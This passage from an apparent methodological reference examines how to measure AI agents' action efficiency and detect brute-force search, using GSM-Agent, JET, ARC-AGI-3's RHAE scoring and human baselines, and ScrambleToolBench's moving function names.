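Another experiment in the same paper bears more directly on brute force. Models saw each query's result immediately in one condition, and saw all the results only after the last query in the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3-mini and o4-mini, all from 2025, did about equally well either way on circuits and ciphers. Apparently they made little use of earlier results when choosing the next query, which is characteristic of brute-force search. Both conditions had ten turns, so counting turns could not have revealed this.

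But a fixed plan isn't always bad. On a circuit with eight inputs, o4-mini began with all the inputs off and then mostly switched them on one at a time. Yin and colleagues cite this as an inefficient, exhaustive strategy, yet in their appendix they recommend almost the same sequence as a systematic way to identify a circuit. o4-mini's mistake was in the conclusion it drew from the results, and it got every test question wrong.

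### Calls made after the agent had enough

For most work outside puzzles, nobody can compute a minimum beforehand. An evaluator can instead look back over a finished run, find the first point at which the agent had enough evidence, and count what came after:

extra calls = T − t_enough,

where t_enough is the number of calls the agent had made by that point. In the invented puzzle run above, one arrangement remained after the fourth call, so two of the six calls were extra. This count is fair, because the agent could have deduced that only one arrangement was left.

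*GSM-Agent* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies this comparison to document search. It takes school arithmetic problems, separates each question from the facts needed to answer it, and puts each fact into a document in a large database. The agent sees the question and has to search for the facts. The paper defines "extra rounds" as the tool calls an agent makes after it has found all the relevant documents. OpenAI's o3 averaged 4.89 extra rounds and GPT-5 averaged 2.18.

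These averages seem to cover only the runs in which the agent found every document. Qwen3-235B averages 4.40 extra rounds but only 1.13 calls per task, which would be impossible if both averages covered all runs. o3 found all the documents in 53% of tasks, so its average would leave out almost half of them. It answered 68% of tasks correctly, so in at least 15% it reached the right answer without the full set, either by guessing well or because it needed fewer documents than the measure requires.

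This count is also unfair because it relies on hindsight. If the question is how much Alice spent in total and the agent has found two receipts, it can learn whether there is a third only by searching again. The number of documents per problem ranges from 1 to 14, and the agent isn't told how many to expect. A further search that finds nothing counts as extra, although a careful person would have made it too.

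When the answer is an explanation rather than a number, even the evaluator may find it hard to tell when the evidence was complete. In *JET*, Choi, Han and Lee (2026) therefore test the agent at every step. Their agents answer questions about how a codebase works by searching and reading its files. After each step, the researchers force the agent to write three answers using what it has found so far. A judge model, GPT-6 Luna, scores each answer against a reference answer, and the mean of the three is the step's score. The earliest step with the highest score is the "golden step", and all later steps count as over-exploration. On one question, Qwen3-8B gave a better answer when forced to reply after its third call than it gave at the end, 26 calls later.

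The golden step depends on noisy scores, and Choi and colleagues did not have people check the labels. A lucky set of answers can place it too early, and noise can also place it too late. If an agent has enough after step 8 and the quality then stays level until step 20, random variation determines which of those 13 steps scores highest. If there are no ties, each is equally likely, so the golden step would on average be step 14 and the method would miss half the surplus. For training runs by a stronger model, the reference is that run's own final answer, so the golden step marks when the agent could best reproduce that answer, whether or not it was right.

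The agent never sees these scores, but Choi and colleagues offer good evidence that some of the surplus was avoidable without hindsight. They cut each training run at its golden step, added a short explanation of why the evidence was sufficient, and trained the agents on the result. Two small models trained on their own runs then made 11% to 33% fewer calls on new questions, while their scores changed by no more than about one point on scales of 50 and 100. The trained agents had no reference answers to consult, so they must have learned to recognize sufficiency at least partly from the evidence they had gathered.

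Cutting the runs at an arbitrary point worked much worse than cutting them at the golden step. When the researchers cut each of Ministral's runs at its halfway point, the trained agent made 54% fewer calls, but its score fell from 35.8 to 29.7 out of 50. When they cut at the golden step, it made 12% fewer calls and scored 34.8.

They also tried a judge without hindsight. After every step, GPT-6 Luna read the question and the evidence, with no reference answer, and ended the run when it considered the evidence sufficient. This halved the calls made by a version of Qwen3-8B trained on a stronger model's runs, from 22.7 to 11.3, but lowered its score from 37.1 to 34.5. Some of the calls that a capable judge considered unnecessary had been improving the answer.

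Many extra calls are checks. *RideWay* (2026) compared an efficiency score with people's choices between pairs of runs. In 11 cases, people preferred the run with more tool calls even though the score ranked it lower, and in all 11 the additional calls were mainly verification. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) describes a successful run in which the agent kept taking finer measurements after it had every value it needed. Whether those measurements were wasteful depends on how serious an error would have been, which the agent had to judge without knowing that its first values were sufficient.

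Calls made after the agent has what it needs are also not good evidence of brute force, even when they are wasted. An agent that tries options until one works has a reason to stop as soon as one does. Carrying on suggests that it failed to recognize success or wanted to be sure. Blind search is more likely to appear earlier. *Beyond Task Success* gives an example from a task about wind and solar power, on which the model Kimi K3 used 70 calls and its successor K3.1 Pro used 29. Nineteen of K3's calls were requests to zoom in on an image without specifying where. Eleven failed and the other eight returned the whole image. We don't need hindsight to see that these calls were useless, because the first few results already showed it.

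## Comparing the count with people playing for the first time

In the puzzles above, the agent knew what it had to find out. If it first has to discover the rules and the goal, nobody can compute how many actions that should take. A designer can find the shortest winning route, but only by already knowing the game. The alternative is to count the actions people take when they try the task for the first time. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, does this for 135 small games.

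### The games and the people who tested them

Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, a player can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody tells the player the goal or what each control does. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine rules learned in earlier ones. According to the paper *ARC-AGI-3*, the designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols so that the games require little beyond a basic sense of objects, shapes and physics. ARC Prize has published 25 of the games and keeps the other 110, which are harder, for official scoring.

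Members of the public tried the games at a testing centre in San Francisco. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. About ten people played each game. Each person had one attempt per game, with about 20 minutes to play and 30 at most. ARC Prize used a game only if at least two people had finished every level.

For each level, ARC Prize sets the human baseline at the median number of actions among the people who completed it. When the number of people is even, it uses the higher of the two middle counts, so the baseline is the third-lowest count whether four or five people completed the level.

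This baseline includes the actions that people took while exploring. ARC Prize also records an "optimal playthrough", an estimate of the fewest actions needed by someone who already understands the game. The difference between that estimate and the best first-time performance is roughly the number of actions that even a very good player uses for exploration.

### How RHAE turns counts into a score

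The official score is Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). ARC Prize calculates it as follows:

1. For each level the agent completes, divide the human baseline h by the agent's action count a, and square the result.
2. Cap the level's score at 1.15. A level that the agent doesn't complete scores 0.
3. Average the level scores within a game, weighting each by its level number, so that level 5 counts five times as much as level 1.
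4. Limit the game's score to the completed levels' share of the total weight.
5. Average the scores of all the games.

For a game with n levels, of which the agent completes the first k, the formulas are

level score: S_l = min(1.15, (h_l / a_l)²)

game score: min( Σ_{l≤k} l / Σ_{l≤n} l , Σ_{l≤k} l · S_l / Σ_{l≤n} l ).

Suppose an agent plays a game with five levels and gets stuck on the last one:

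| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 15 | 30 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 40 | Unfinished | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The game score is 5.5 / 15, or 36.7%. This is below the limit for unfinished levels, which is 10 / 15, or 66.7%, so the limit does not change the score. If the agent had used half the baseline number of actions on each of the first four levels, the capped scores would have averaged 76.7%, and the limit would have reduced this to 66.7%.

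ARC Prize scores each level separately because levels differ so much in length. In the public game vc33, level 6 takes about 50 actions and level 1 takes fewer than five. If the score used the total for the whole game, five wasted moves on level 6 would outweigh everything the agent did on level 1. ARC Prize also caps the ratio for each level, because an agent that found a 2-action exploit on a level with a baseline of 20 would otherwise have a ratio of 10, enough to hide poor play everywhere else.

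The formula printed in the paper, min(1.15, h/a)², doesn't match the stated cap. It applies the cap before squaring, which allows a level score of 1.3225, while the paper's text and ARC Prize's documentation both give a maximum of 115%. A higher cap lets an agent make up for a worse level. With the 115% cap, an agent that reaches the maximum on the first four levels of a five-level game can use 20% more actions than the baseline on the fifth and still score 100%. Under the printed formula, it could use 68% more. In both cases, an agent can get a perfect score without matching people on every level, although ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a perfect score as matching them on every level.

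RHAE also combines how many levels an agent completes with how many actions it takes, which anyone looking for brute force needs to measure separately. An agent that completes three levels out of five at exactly the human baseline scores 40%, and so does an agent that completes all five with 58% more actions than the baseline on each. Only the second has a high action count. The number of actions an agent takes on a level it fails doesn't affect its score, so the agent in the table gets zero for level 5 whether it gave up at once or made 150 moves.

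### Stopping at five times the human median

Running a frontier model through the whole test can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so ARC Prize stops an agent when it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level. An agent that needed more actions than that would have earned less than (1/5)² = 4% of the level's credit. The paper therefore calls the effect of this cutoff on scores negligible.

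That is true for that one level, but the levels come in order, so an agent that ARC Prize stops on level 2 never reaches level 3. In the same five-level game, an agent might match people on level 1, need six times the baseline on level 2, and match people again on the other three. It would score (1 + 2/36 + 3 + 4 + 5) / 15 = 87% without the cutoff, but only 1 / 15, or 6.7%, with it.

An agent that explores for a long time and then applies what it has learned is doing something quite unlike brute force. The cutoff does little harm only if an agent that is slow on one level will also be slow on the next. That is a fair assumption about a program that keeps guessing, but a slow learner may well be faster on the next level.

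### Screening against random play

A low action count is better evidence of reasoning if random guessing rarely works. The designers checked for this before they accepted a level. In one check, a program tried up to a million random moves and had to fail on every level after the first. In another, software mapped a level's possible states and the actions that lead from one to another, then used the map to estimate how often a random player would win, for which the designers set a threshold of 1 in 10,000.

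The map catches levels that the simpler check can miss. If an attempt lasts 100 moves, a million moves amount to 10,000 attempts. If random play has a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning a level on each attempt, the probability that it never wins in those 10,000 attempts is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%.

The opening levels are exempt because they are tutorials. A random player wins the first level of the game ls20 once in 355 attempts. The paper accepts that an agent may complete a tutorial by chance, and gives these levels the smallest weight.

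With the threshold, we can quantify part of the likelihood ratio from the start of this reference. An agent playing at random has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing a later level at its first attempt. For two such levels, if they are independent, the chance is at most 1 in 100 million. So an agent that completes level after level at a human pace isn't playing at random.

The screening doesn't cover more systematic search. A program can remember every screen it has seen and avoid moves that lead nowhere new. Remembering earlier tries only halves the average number of tries at the combination lock, but memory can reduce the number of actions far more in a game where a random player keeps returning to the same few positions.

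### What the 2025 preview showed

Before the full launch, ARC Prize ran a 30-day competition on six games, three of which it kept hidden for the final scoring. These were the top submissions:

| Agent | Method | Levels | Actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Neural network that predicts which actions will change the screen | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
| Fluxonian | Language model with a small specialized language | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |
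| Blind Squirrel | Map of visited states, with a learned ranking of moves | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
| Play Zero Agent | Random moves and a language model that reads video | 5 | 7,226 | 4.37% |
| Tomas Engine | Language model; crashed often | 1 | 79 | 3.70% |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | Map of visited screens | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
| GuidedRandomAgent | Random moves restricted by rules | 11 | 39,881 | 2.24% |

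StochasticGoose, from the research company Tufa Labs, won with about 14,200 actions per completed level. In vc33, whose first level takes fewer than five actions, it began with nearly 350 clicks that did nothing. It then learned which parts of the screen responded and clicked there, so it used feedback mainly to learn whether an action had any effect. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the top two entries as exploring widely "in the hope of encountering a winning combination by chance".

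Here StochasticGoose used a brute-force method and had a huge action count. But we know the method from the agent's design, and we could not have learned from the count alone that it stopped clicking on parts of the screen where clicks did nothing.

Fluxonian used less than a twentieth as many actions and scored higher than Blind Squirrel while completing fewer than half as many levels. These totals are only weak evidence that the language model reasoned while the others searched, because they include actions on levels that the agents never finished, and the agents finished different sets of levels. Fluxonian's 2,378 actions per completed level are also far more than people need. ARC Prize's charts of human play on the public preview games stop at 600 actions for a whole game, though a few people went beyond that.

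Tomas Engine has by far the lowest count because it kept crashing. It still scored slightly higher than an agent that completed 12 levels.

ARC Prize concluded from the preview that random search worked too well on some of the games, and promised to make later games more resistant to it.

### From under 1% to fewer actions than people

When the full benchmark appeared in March 2026, no frontier model reached 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* lists 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 0.26% for GPT-5.4, 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.00% for Grok 4.20.

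A model can score this low without wasting actions. In a six-level game, the first level carries 1/21 of the weight, or 4.8%. A model that completed only the first level of one game in ten, in as few actions as people took, would score about 0.5%. The low scores show that the models mostly failed to finish levels, and the five-times cutoff would have stopped any long brute-force search.

Some models did get stuck this way. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past level 1. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once the harness let it keep its earlier reasoning.

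Scores rose quickly from July. These figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

The harness still matters a great deal. GPT-6 Astra, the GPT-6 version that ARC Prize studied most closely, scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's plainer standard harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives standard-harness scores of 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 49.8% for Gemini 4 Argon.

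ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares Astra's action counts with people's on each level. At the highest reasoning effort, and with OpenAI's own method of preserving reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels. On average, it used 51.7% fewer actions per level.

RHAE hardly reflects an advantage of that size because it caps each level's score at 1.15. An agent reaches the cap when it uses 6.7% fewer actions than the baseline. An agent that uses half as many actions as the baseline has a squared ratio of 4 but still scores 1.15. The raw counts are therefore more useful than the scores for comparing the best models, most of which now score within three points of each other.

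Astra took too few actions to have done much brute-force search in the games themselves. It typically needed about half as many as the baseline, which consists of first attempts by people who completed the level. Its notes also suggest that it relied little on such search. ARC Prize found that Astra kept a compact record of objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans. In one game, it wrote down in order which mechanisms to extend and which to shorten. Astra could still have tried many options in its hidden reasoning, which does not add to the action count.

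These results led ARC Prize to revise one of its hypotheses. Before the launch, it expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI, because even a model that solved a game might need far more exploration than a person. ARC Prize now thinks this is still true of brute-force approaches, but that frontier models show "a more binary-like pattern". Once a model has learned how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

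If that is right, action counts on completed levels distinguish programs like StochasticGoose from frontier models much better than they distinguish one frontier model from another. A weaker model would mainly complete fewer levels, and its counts on the levels it did complete might be indistinguishable from a person's.

Entrants in the 2026 competition, who had to run their agents offline on limited hardware, also moved away from the methods that won the preview. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an agent built on an open model that tests guesses about a game's rules with short batches of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses. The agent scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard, running on a single graphics card. Tufa Labs won the competition with 72.56%, according to Faisal.

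### Objections to the human baseline

At launch, the baseline for a level was the second-best result among about ten first-time players, a demanding standard for human performance, and scores were capped at 100%. In April 2026 ARC Prize changed the baseline to the upper median and raised the cap to 115%. One reason it gave for changing the baseline was luck. In at least one level, an early choice that the player had no way to judge could rule out the shortest solution, so a very tight baseline penalized bad luck as if it were bad reasoning. The higher cap was meant to keep one weak level from spoiling the score of an otherwise excellent game.

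ARC Prize put the combined effect at about half a percentage point for both people and AI, which is small in absolute terms but large relative to the launch scores. Opus 4.6 ranks first in the revised paper with 0.50%, up from third in the original figures. GPT-5.4 fell from 0.26% to 0.20%, which a more lenient rule can't explain, so the runs or settings probably changed too. The order of models at scores this low is not meaningful.

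Even with the new baseline, a typical human score is below 100%. OpenAI estimates from the published game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. One reason is that people often didn't finish. In ARC Prize's table of the public games, 145 of 342 plays (42%) ended with every level solved. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people solved each one. Many readers in March compared that 100% with a model's RHAE of 1%, but the two figures measure different things.

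Critics object to squaring the ratio because it makes a wasteful agent look much worse than its action count does. An agent that takes ten times as many actions as the baseline gets 1% of the credit instead of 10%. ARC Prize replies that a plain ratio is too generous, since an agent that took twice as many actions as the human baseline would still get 50%, and the score would barely separate near-human play from clearly worse play.

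Squaring the ratio can change which of two agents scores higher over a whole game, though not on a single level. Suppose one agent completes all five levels, taking twice the baseline number of actions on each, and another matches the baseline on the first three and gets stuck on the fourth. With a plain ratio they score 50% and 40%. With squaring they score 25% and 40%, so the agent that got stuck ranks higher. Squaring is defensible in a benchmark of efficiency, but someone who needs an agent to finish its work might prefer the other order.

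The human samples are small, especially on the last levels, which have the most weight. Only two of the 12 people who played sp80 completed its sixth and final level. The upper median of two counts is the higher one, so the person who took more actions sets the baseline for 6/21, or 29%, of the game's score. An agent that takes 60 actions gets the maximum for the level if that person took 80, but only 69% if that person took 50. ARC Prize tested more than 450 people in all and believes its study is the largest of its kind for an AI benchmark, but the total doesn't make the baseline for any one level more precise. Averaging over many games reduces the effect on the overall score, but claims about a single level or game are much less secure.

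The baseline also describes a select group, because it includes only players who completed the level. Ten people played ft09 and four finished it. The baseline for its last level is the third-fastest of those four, so an agent that matches it has done about as well as the third-best of ten people. ARC Prize's documentation calls the standard "typical proficient human performance", which is fair for a level like this one. Leaving out the players who did not finish made the models' shortfall in March look larger than a comparison with all the testers would have. It also makes Astra's result more impressive, since the model beat the median of the people who succeeded.

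Incentives may have raised the human counts. Pressing a key takes almost no effort, and the testers earned their bonus for finishing games, not for saving moves. They probably made some idle key presses that a more careful player would have avoided, though a few restarted levels they had already worked out to solve them in fewer moves. Models aren't told how ARC Prize scores them either, according to OpenAI, but they produce a new response, often with a lot of reasoning, before each action. Part of Astra's 51.7% advantage may therefore come from people's willingness to press a key and see what happens.

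Another difference is that people see a coloured picture, while models receive each frame as text. ARC Prize maintains that both had identical information, which is true in a narrow sense, but finding a shape among 4,096 cells of text is a different task from spotting it on a screen. A model that misreads the grid may waste actions for reasons unrelated to its ability to infer rules.

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper responds with an experiment on Opus 4.6. On a variant of the game tr87, the model's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% when researchers gave it a specially built harness without changing the format of the frames, so the text format hadn't made that game impossible. In bp35, the model scored 0.0% with and without the harness, and the experiment doesn't show whether perception was part of the problem there. The text format can also help a model by giving it exact positions. Astra's notes list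 the coordinates of individual controls, which a person would have to judge by eye.

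## Reading the log to tell blind search from purposeful exploration

Two agents can use the same number of actions but work in different ways. *Resource-Bounded Discovery of Reusable Actions* (Klein-Seetharaman, 2026) gave agents eight locked doors and 36 actions to open them. An agent can open the doors by examining them repeatedly. Each time it examines a door, it receives the key to a randomly chosen door, often a key it already has. This takes about 30 actions on average. The agent can also combine two of the parts it picks up along the way into a machine that makes the key to any door. A competent agent that does this needs 18 to 21 actions.

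An agent that finishes in 24 actions may have built the machine and wasted a few moves, or it may have been lucky with grinding, which finishes within 24 actions about 31% of the time. Success doesn't show which method the agent used either, because grinding alone opens every door within 36 actions in about 82% of episodes. The best of the five models in this small pilot, Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded in six episodes out of eight. An evaluator has to read the log to find out which method an agent used.

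### Five signs and how to compute them

| Sign of blind search | What to compute from the log |
|---|---|
| Repeated actions in an unchanged state | Share of actions that repeat an earlier action and get the same result |
| Actions with no effect | Share of actions that change nothing and return nothing new |
| Options tried in listed order | Correlation between the order in which the agent first tries the options and their order in the list |
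| No change of approach after a refutation | Number of further actions that rely on an assumption after a result has contradicted it |
| No speed-up on later tasks | Slope of the action count from one related task to the next |

For repeats, *DeLoop* (2026) gives a definition that a program can apply. Write each call a in a standard form κ(a), so that differences in formatting don't matter, and pair it with its result o. Step t is a repeat if

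(κ(a_t), o_t) = (κ(a_j), o_j) for some earlier step j.

The share of repeats is the number of repeated calls that return the same result, divided by the number of steps. An agent that keeps checking whether a job has finished therefore isn't penalized when the answer changes. In one run, an agent counting clusters of servers made the same search three times and got the same coordinates each time because it had never marked the server as visited. Two of the three searches were repeats.

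Other papers define a repeat differently. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counts an action only from the third time the agent takes it in the same state. *OdysseyArena* (2026) counts only immediate repeats that make no progress. If an agent walks back and forth between two rooms for six moves, four are repeats under the *DeLoop* definition, two under the rule in *Stop Going in Circles* and none under *OdysseyArena*'s. When the evaluator can see the full state, comparing states is safer than comparing results. *TIDE* (2026) converts each state to a short code, or hash, and looks for codes that recur.

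Repeats often accompany failure. In *Stop Going in Circles*, 159 of 334 runs contained them, and 135 of those failed. The other 24 succeeded, so a few repeats are weak evidence on their own. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) suggests that such loops can arise because a failed move leaves the agent looking at the same scene, with nothing new to prompt a different choice.

Comparing the state before and after each action shows which actions had no effect. This would catch StochasticGoose's hundreds of clicks that changed nothing in the ARC-AGI-3 preview. In tasks where the agent asks questions instead of changing the state, ZebraArena's effectiveness rate serves the same purpose. The agent still learns something from its first ineffective click on an object, so only later ones suggest blind search.

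A low rate of waste doesn't rule out brute force, because an agent that carefully carried out a brute-force search would have a waste rate of zero. Klein-Seetharaman found that between 22% and 43% of the models' actions made no progress, but the listed kinds of waste don't include finding a key twice.

A program can miss repeats in which the agent rewords a failed request, so some researchers have a model judge the log. *The Cognitive Bandwidth Bottleneck* (2026) instructs its judge to mark any action that follows negative feedback and is functionally equivalent to an earlier one. The judge in *CARE-PO* (2026) looked for calls that the agent could have dropped or merged with a neighbouring call, and flagged 61% of one base model's calls. This standard is much looser than repetition, and the judge applies it with the benefit of hindsight.

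For listed order, a convenient measure is Kendall's τ. With n options,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2),

where C is the number of pairs that the agent tried in listed order and D the number it tried in reverse. If the list is A to E and the agent tries A, B, D, C, E, nine pairs are in order and one is reversed, so τ is 0.8. The evaluator should reshuffle the list between runs. If τ stays near 1, position is driving the choice. That is harmless on a combination lock, where every order is equally good. It is a bad sign only once the agent has evidence that favours some options over others.

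The last two signs are harder to measure in ordinary work, because the evaluator must know which results refute which assumptions and which tasks share the same rules. ScrambleToolBench, published in August 2026, controls both.

### ScrambleToolBench

The benchmark gives its 28 functions meaningless names and disguises their inputs, their output labels and the words for success and failure. An episode consists of five tasks in a row, such as finding a backup script among the scheduled jobs and extracting its log file. Each task needs four functions and a submission, so an agent that knows the functions can finish it in five actions. The agent may use up to 100, and it keeps its history from one task to the next.

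Toh and colleagues ran 15 models without added memory on 20 episodes per condition. They added three disturbances, first separately and then together: names that move to other functions between tasks, random timeouts, and tasks that the agent must finish within ten actions of a trigger. These are the shares of episodes in which the agent solved all five tasks:

| Condition | Mean of 15 models | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
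|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary names | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Meaningless names | 32% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Meaningless names that move | 23% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Meaningless names and timeouts | 26% | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Meaningless names and ten-action limits | 19% | 70% | 80% | 65% |
| All disturbances | 3% | 0% | 20% | 25% |

The meaningless names alone account for most of the fall from 93% to 3%. Models varied widely around the mean at that stage, with three still completing every episode and GPT-5.4 completing 10%. The two Gemini models in the table account for all of the final 3%. With all the disturbances applied, Claude Sonnet 5 completed no episodes but solved 2.85 of the five tasks on average.

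Agents with similar action totals behaved differently here too. When names moved, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 158.9 actions in the episodes it completed and Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 162.7. But Sonnet 4.5 made 2.38 stale calls per task (calls to a name that no longer ran the function the agent wanted), while Flash made 0.93.

### Tracing a moved name

Between tasks, seven of the 28 names swap functions in a cycle. An agent with a good record of the old names can find a moved function cheaply. Suppose, to keep the example short, that only four names moved:

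| Name | Function before | Function after |
|---|---|---|
| K | Read a file | List a folder |
| L | Ping a host | Read a file |
| M | Decode text | Ping a host |
| N | List a folder | Decode text |

The agent needs to read a file, so it calls K and gets a folder listing. Its record shows that N used to list folders. Since each function has only one name at a time, N must now do something else, so the agent tries it next. N decodes text, which M used to do, so the agent calls M. M pings a host, which L used to do, so the agent calls L, which reads the file. The agent made four calls, one to read the file and three extra to find the right name.

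With seven names in the cycle, the search takes six extra calls. The search doesn't require knowing how many names moved, or even that they moved in a cycle.

An agent that searched blindly instead would call K, find that it is wrong, and try the other 27 names in any order. The right name is on average the 14th of these, so the agent would make 14 extra calls on average (K and 13 other wrong names) and 27 at worst. Tracing therefore saves eight calls on average and 21 at most.

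Some tasks need no moved function at all. The chance that at least one of a task's four functions has moved is

1 − C(21, 4) / C(28, 4) = 1 − 5,985 / 20,475 ≈ 0.71,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. An agent that traces cycles should therefore need 0.71 × 6 ≈ 4.25 extra actions per task.

### What the models did instead

These are the average actions per task for two of the best models, both at high reasoning effort:

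| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro, fixed names | Gemini 3.1 Pro, moving names | Claude Sonnet 5, fixed names | Claude Sonnet 5, moving names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.6 | 40.5 | 50.4 | 45.9 |
| 2 | 16.5 | 30.0 | 25.9 | 33.4 |
| 3 | 8.2 | 33.6 | 20.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 | 9.0 | 26.8 | 12.7 | 32.9 |
| 5 | 5.7 | 24.3 | 7.0 | 43.2 |

The 40 to 50 actions on the first task are not evidence of brute force, because nobody can know what a function with a meaningless name does before calling it. When the names stayed fixed, both models then got close to the minimum of five actions, so they remembered what they had learned.

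When names moved, the speed-up mostly disappeared. The slope over the last four tasks is

(3(a₅ − a₂) + (a₄ − a₃)) / 10,

where a_i is the average for task i. It is −2.4 actions per task for Gemini and +2.4 for Sonnet, which got slower as it went on.

A steep negative slope can come from hitting the action limit early on rather than from rapid learning. Sonnet's slope at low reasoning effort was −7.5, but it had hit the 100-action limit ten times, mostly on early tasks, and this inflated the averages at the start.

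Toh and colleagues conclude that the models resorted to exhaustive search. They subtract the five necessary actions from each model's average action count on tasks 2 to 5, then divide the remainder by 4.25, the number of extra actions cycle tracing would take. The resulting ratio is 5.6 for Gemini and 7.5 for Sonnet.

These ratios overstate how many actions the models needed to recover from the moves, since they also used more than five actions when nothing had moved. Subtracting each model's average with fixed names leaves 18.8 extra actions for Gemini and 20.6 for Sonnet, between four and five times as many as tracing takes. The reference also assumes a complete record of the old names, but by the end of the first task the models had successfully used only about 21 or 22 of the 28 functions, so some of the chains had gaps.

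A comparison with blind search supports the paper's conclusion better, because the models did about as well as an agent that ignored its record and tried everything. On average, one of the four functions a task needs has moved, so an orderly scan would take about 14 extra calls per task. The models made 19 to 21, or 12 to 15 excluding calls that failed for reasons such as a wrong file name.

The most direct evidence doesn't depend on totals at all. Each time a model discovered that a name had changed, Toh and colleagues checked whether it called the next name in the chain within three actions:

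| Model | Opportunities | Followed the chain | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high effort | 484 | 11.0% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high effort, with memory | 444 | 12.8% | 10.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low effort | 564 | 14.0% | 10.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, medium effort | 590 | 11.9% | 10.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high effort | 604 | 14.1% | 10.6% |

Gemini was no better than chance. Sonnet's small advantage at low and high effort is statistically significant, but deliberate tracing on about 4% of opportunities would be enough to explain it. The paper reports no results for people, who might miss the trick too. It also predates GPT-6 and Gemini 4, which may do better.

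The "memory" in the table is a set of notes on functions and procedures that the model updates and receives at every step. With these notes, Gemini's exact repeats fell from 38.2 to 24.6 per episode and its total actions from 154.9 to 139.9, but it followed the chain barely more often. A high share of repeats can therefore indicate poor memory rather than poor reasoning.

Toh and colleagues call the other common failure belief inertia: acting on a belief after the evidence has refuted it. Qwen 3.6 27B was the worst, with 3.67 stale calls per task. In one episode, it had used a function to search files, but after the names moved, the same call returned empty results. The model kept calling the function with new patterns, on the assumption that the file name was slightly different. A program that looks for exact repeats would miss this because the inputs changed each time.

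An agent can't avoid the first call to a moved name, because that call is how it learns the name has moved. Later calls are harder to judge when calls can also time out, because retrying helps after a random failure but hurts when the rules have changed. When names stayed fixed, Claude Sonnet 5 retried immediately after 72% of timeouts, which was the right response. Under all the disturbances together, it did so after 84%, and its stale calls rose from 2.33 to 5.32 per task.

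The paper's detailed figures don't support its abstract's claim that more reasoning only amplifies resource-intensive brute-force search. With moving names, Sonnet's completion rate rose from 60% at low effort to 100% at high effort, while its average number of actions on later tasks fell from 43.0 to 36.9. It used 13,274 tokens per solved task at low effort, 9,741 at medium and 11,652 at high. Sonnet also made fewer calls to functions it had already explored, down from 164 to 132 per episode. Gemini's completion rate rose from 10% to 90%, and its token use stayed between 3,332 and 3,382 per solved task. Gemini had failed at low effort by quitting early, so more effort did make it search more. The extra reasoning didn't lead either model to the shortcut.

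### Separating exploration errors from exploitation errors

In ScrambleToolBench, the designers knew which action the evidence favoured. *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that flags only moves no sensible strategy would make. The method requires the agent's actions and a map of the environment, but not the agent's reasoning.

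Their agents walk around a grid and see only the current cell and the directions open to them. Some cells contain tasks, which can have other tasks as prerequisites, and the agent has to complete a final goal. Exploration means visiting new cells. Exploitation means going back to a task that the agent has already found and can now complete. At each step, the evaluator works out which cells are worth heading for:

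| Situation | Target cells | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| No known task is ready | Reachable cells it hasn't visited | Explore |
| The goal is ready | The goal | Exploit |
| Another task is ready and there is nowhere new to visit | Tasks that are ready | Exploit |
| Another task is ready and there are new cells to visit | Both kinds | Either |

A move that enters a new cell or completes a task is progress and never an error. Any other move is an error if it brings the agent no closer to any target. With several targets, however, an agent could pace back and forth forever and always be approaching one of them. To catch this, the method computes a stale score from the moves since the last progress:

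S = c + e + n

- c = (distinct connections used) − (distinct cells visited) + 1, which is the number of loops the agent has closed
- e = the sum over connections of max(times used − 2, 0)
- n = the sum over cells of max(times visited − 2, 0)

The full rule for a move is:

- err = 0 if it makes progress
- err = 1 if it brings the agent closer to no target
- err = 0 if there is only one target and the move brings the agent closer to it
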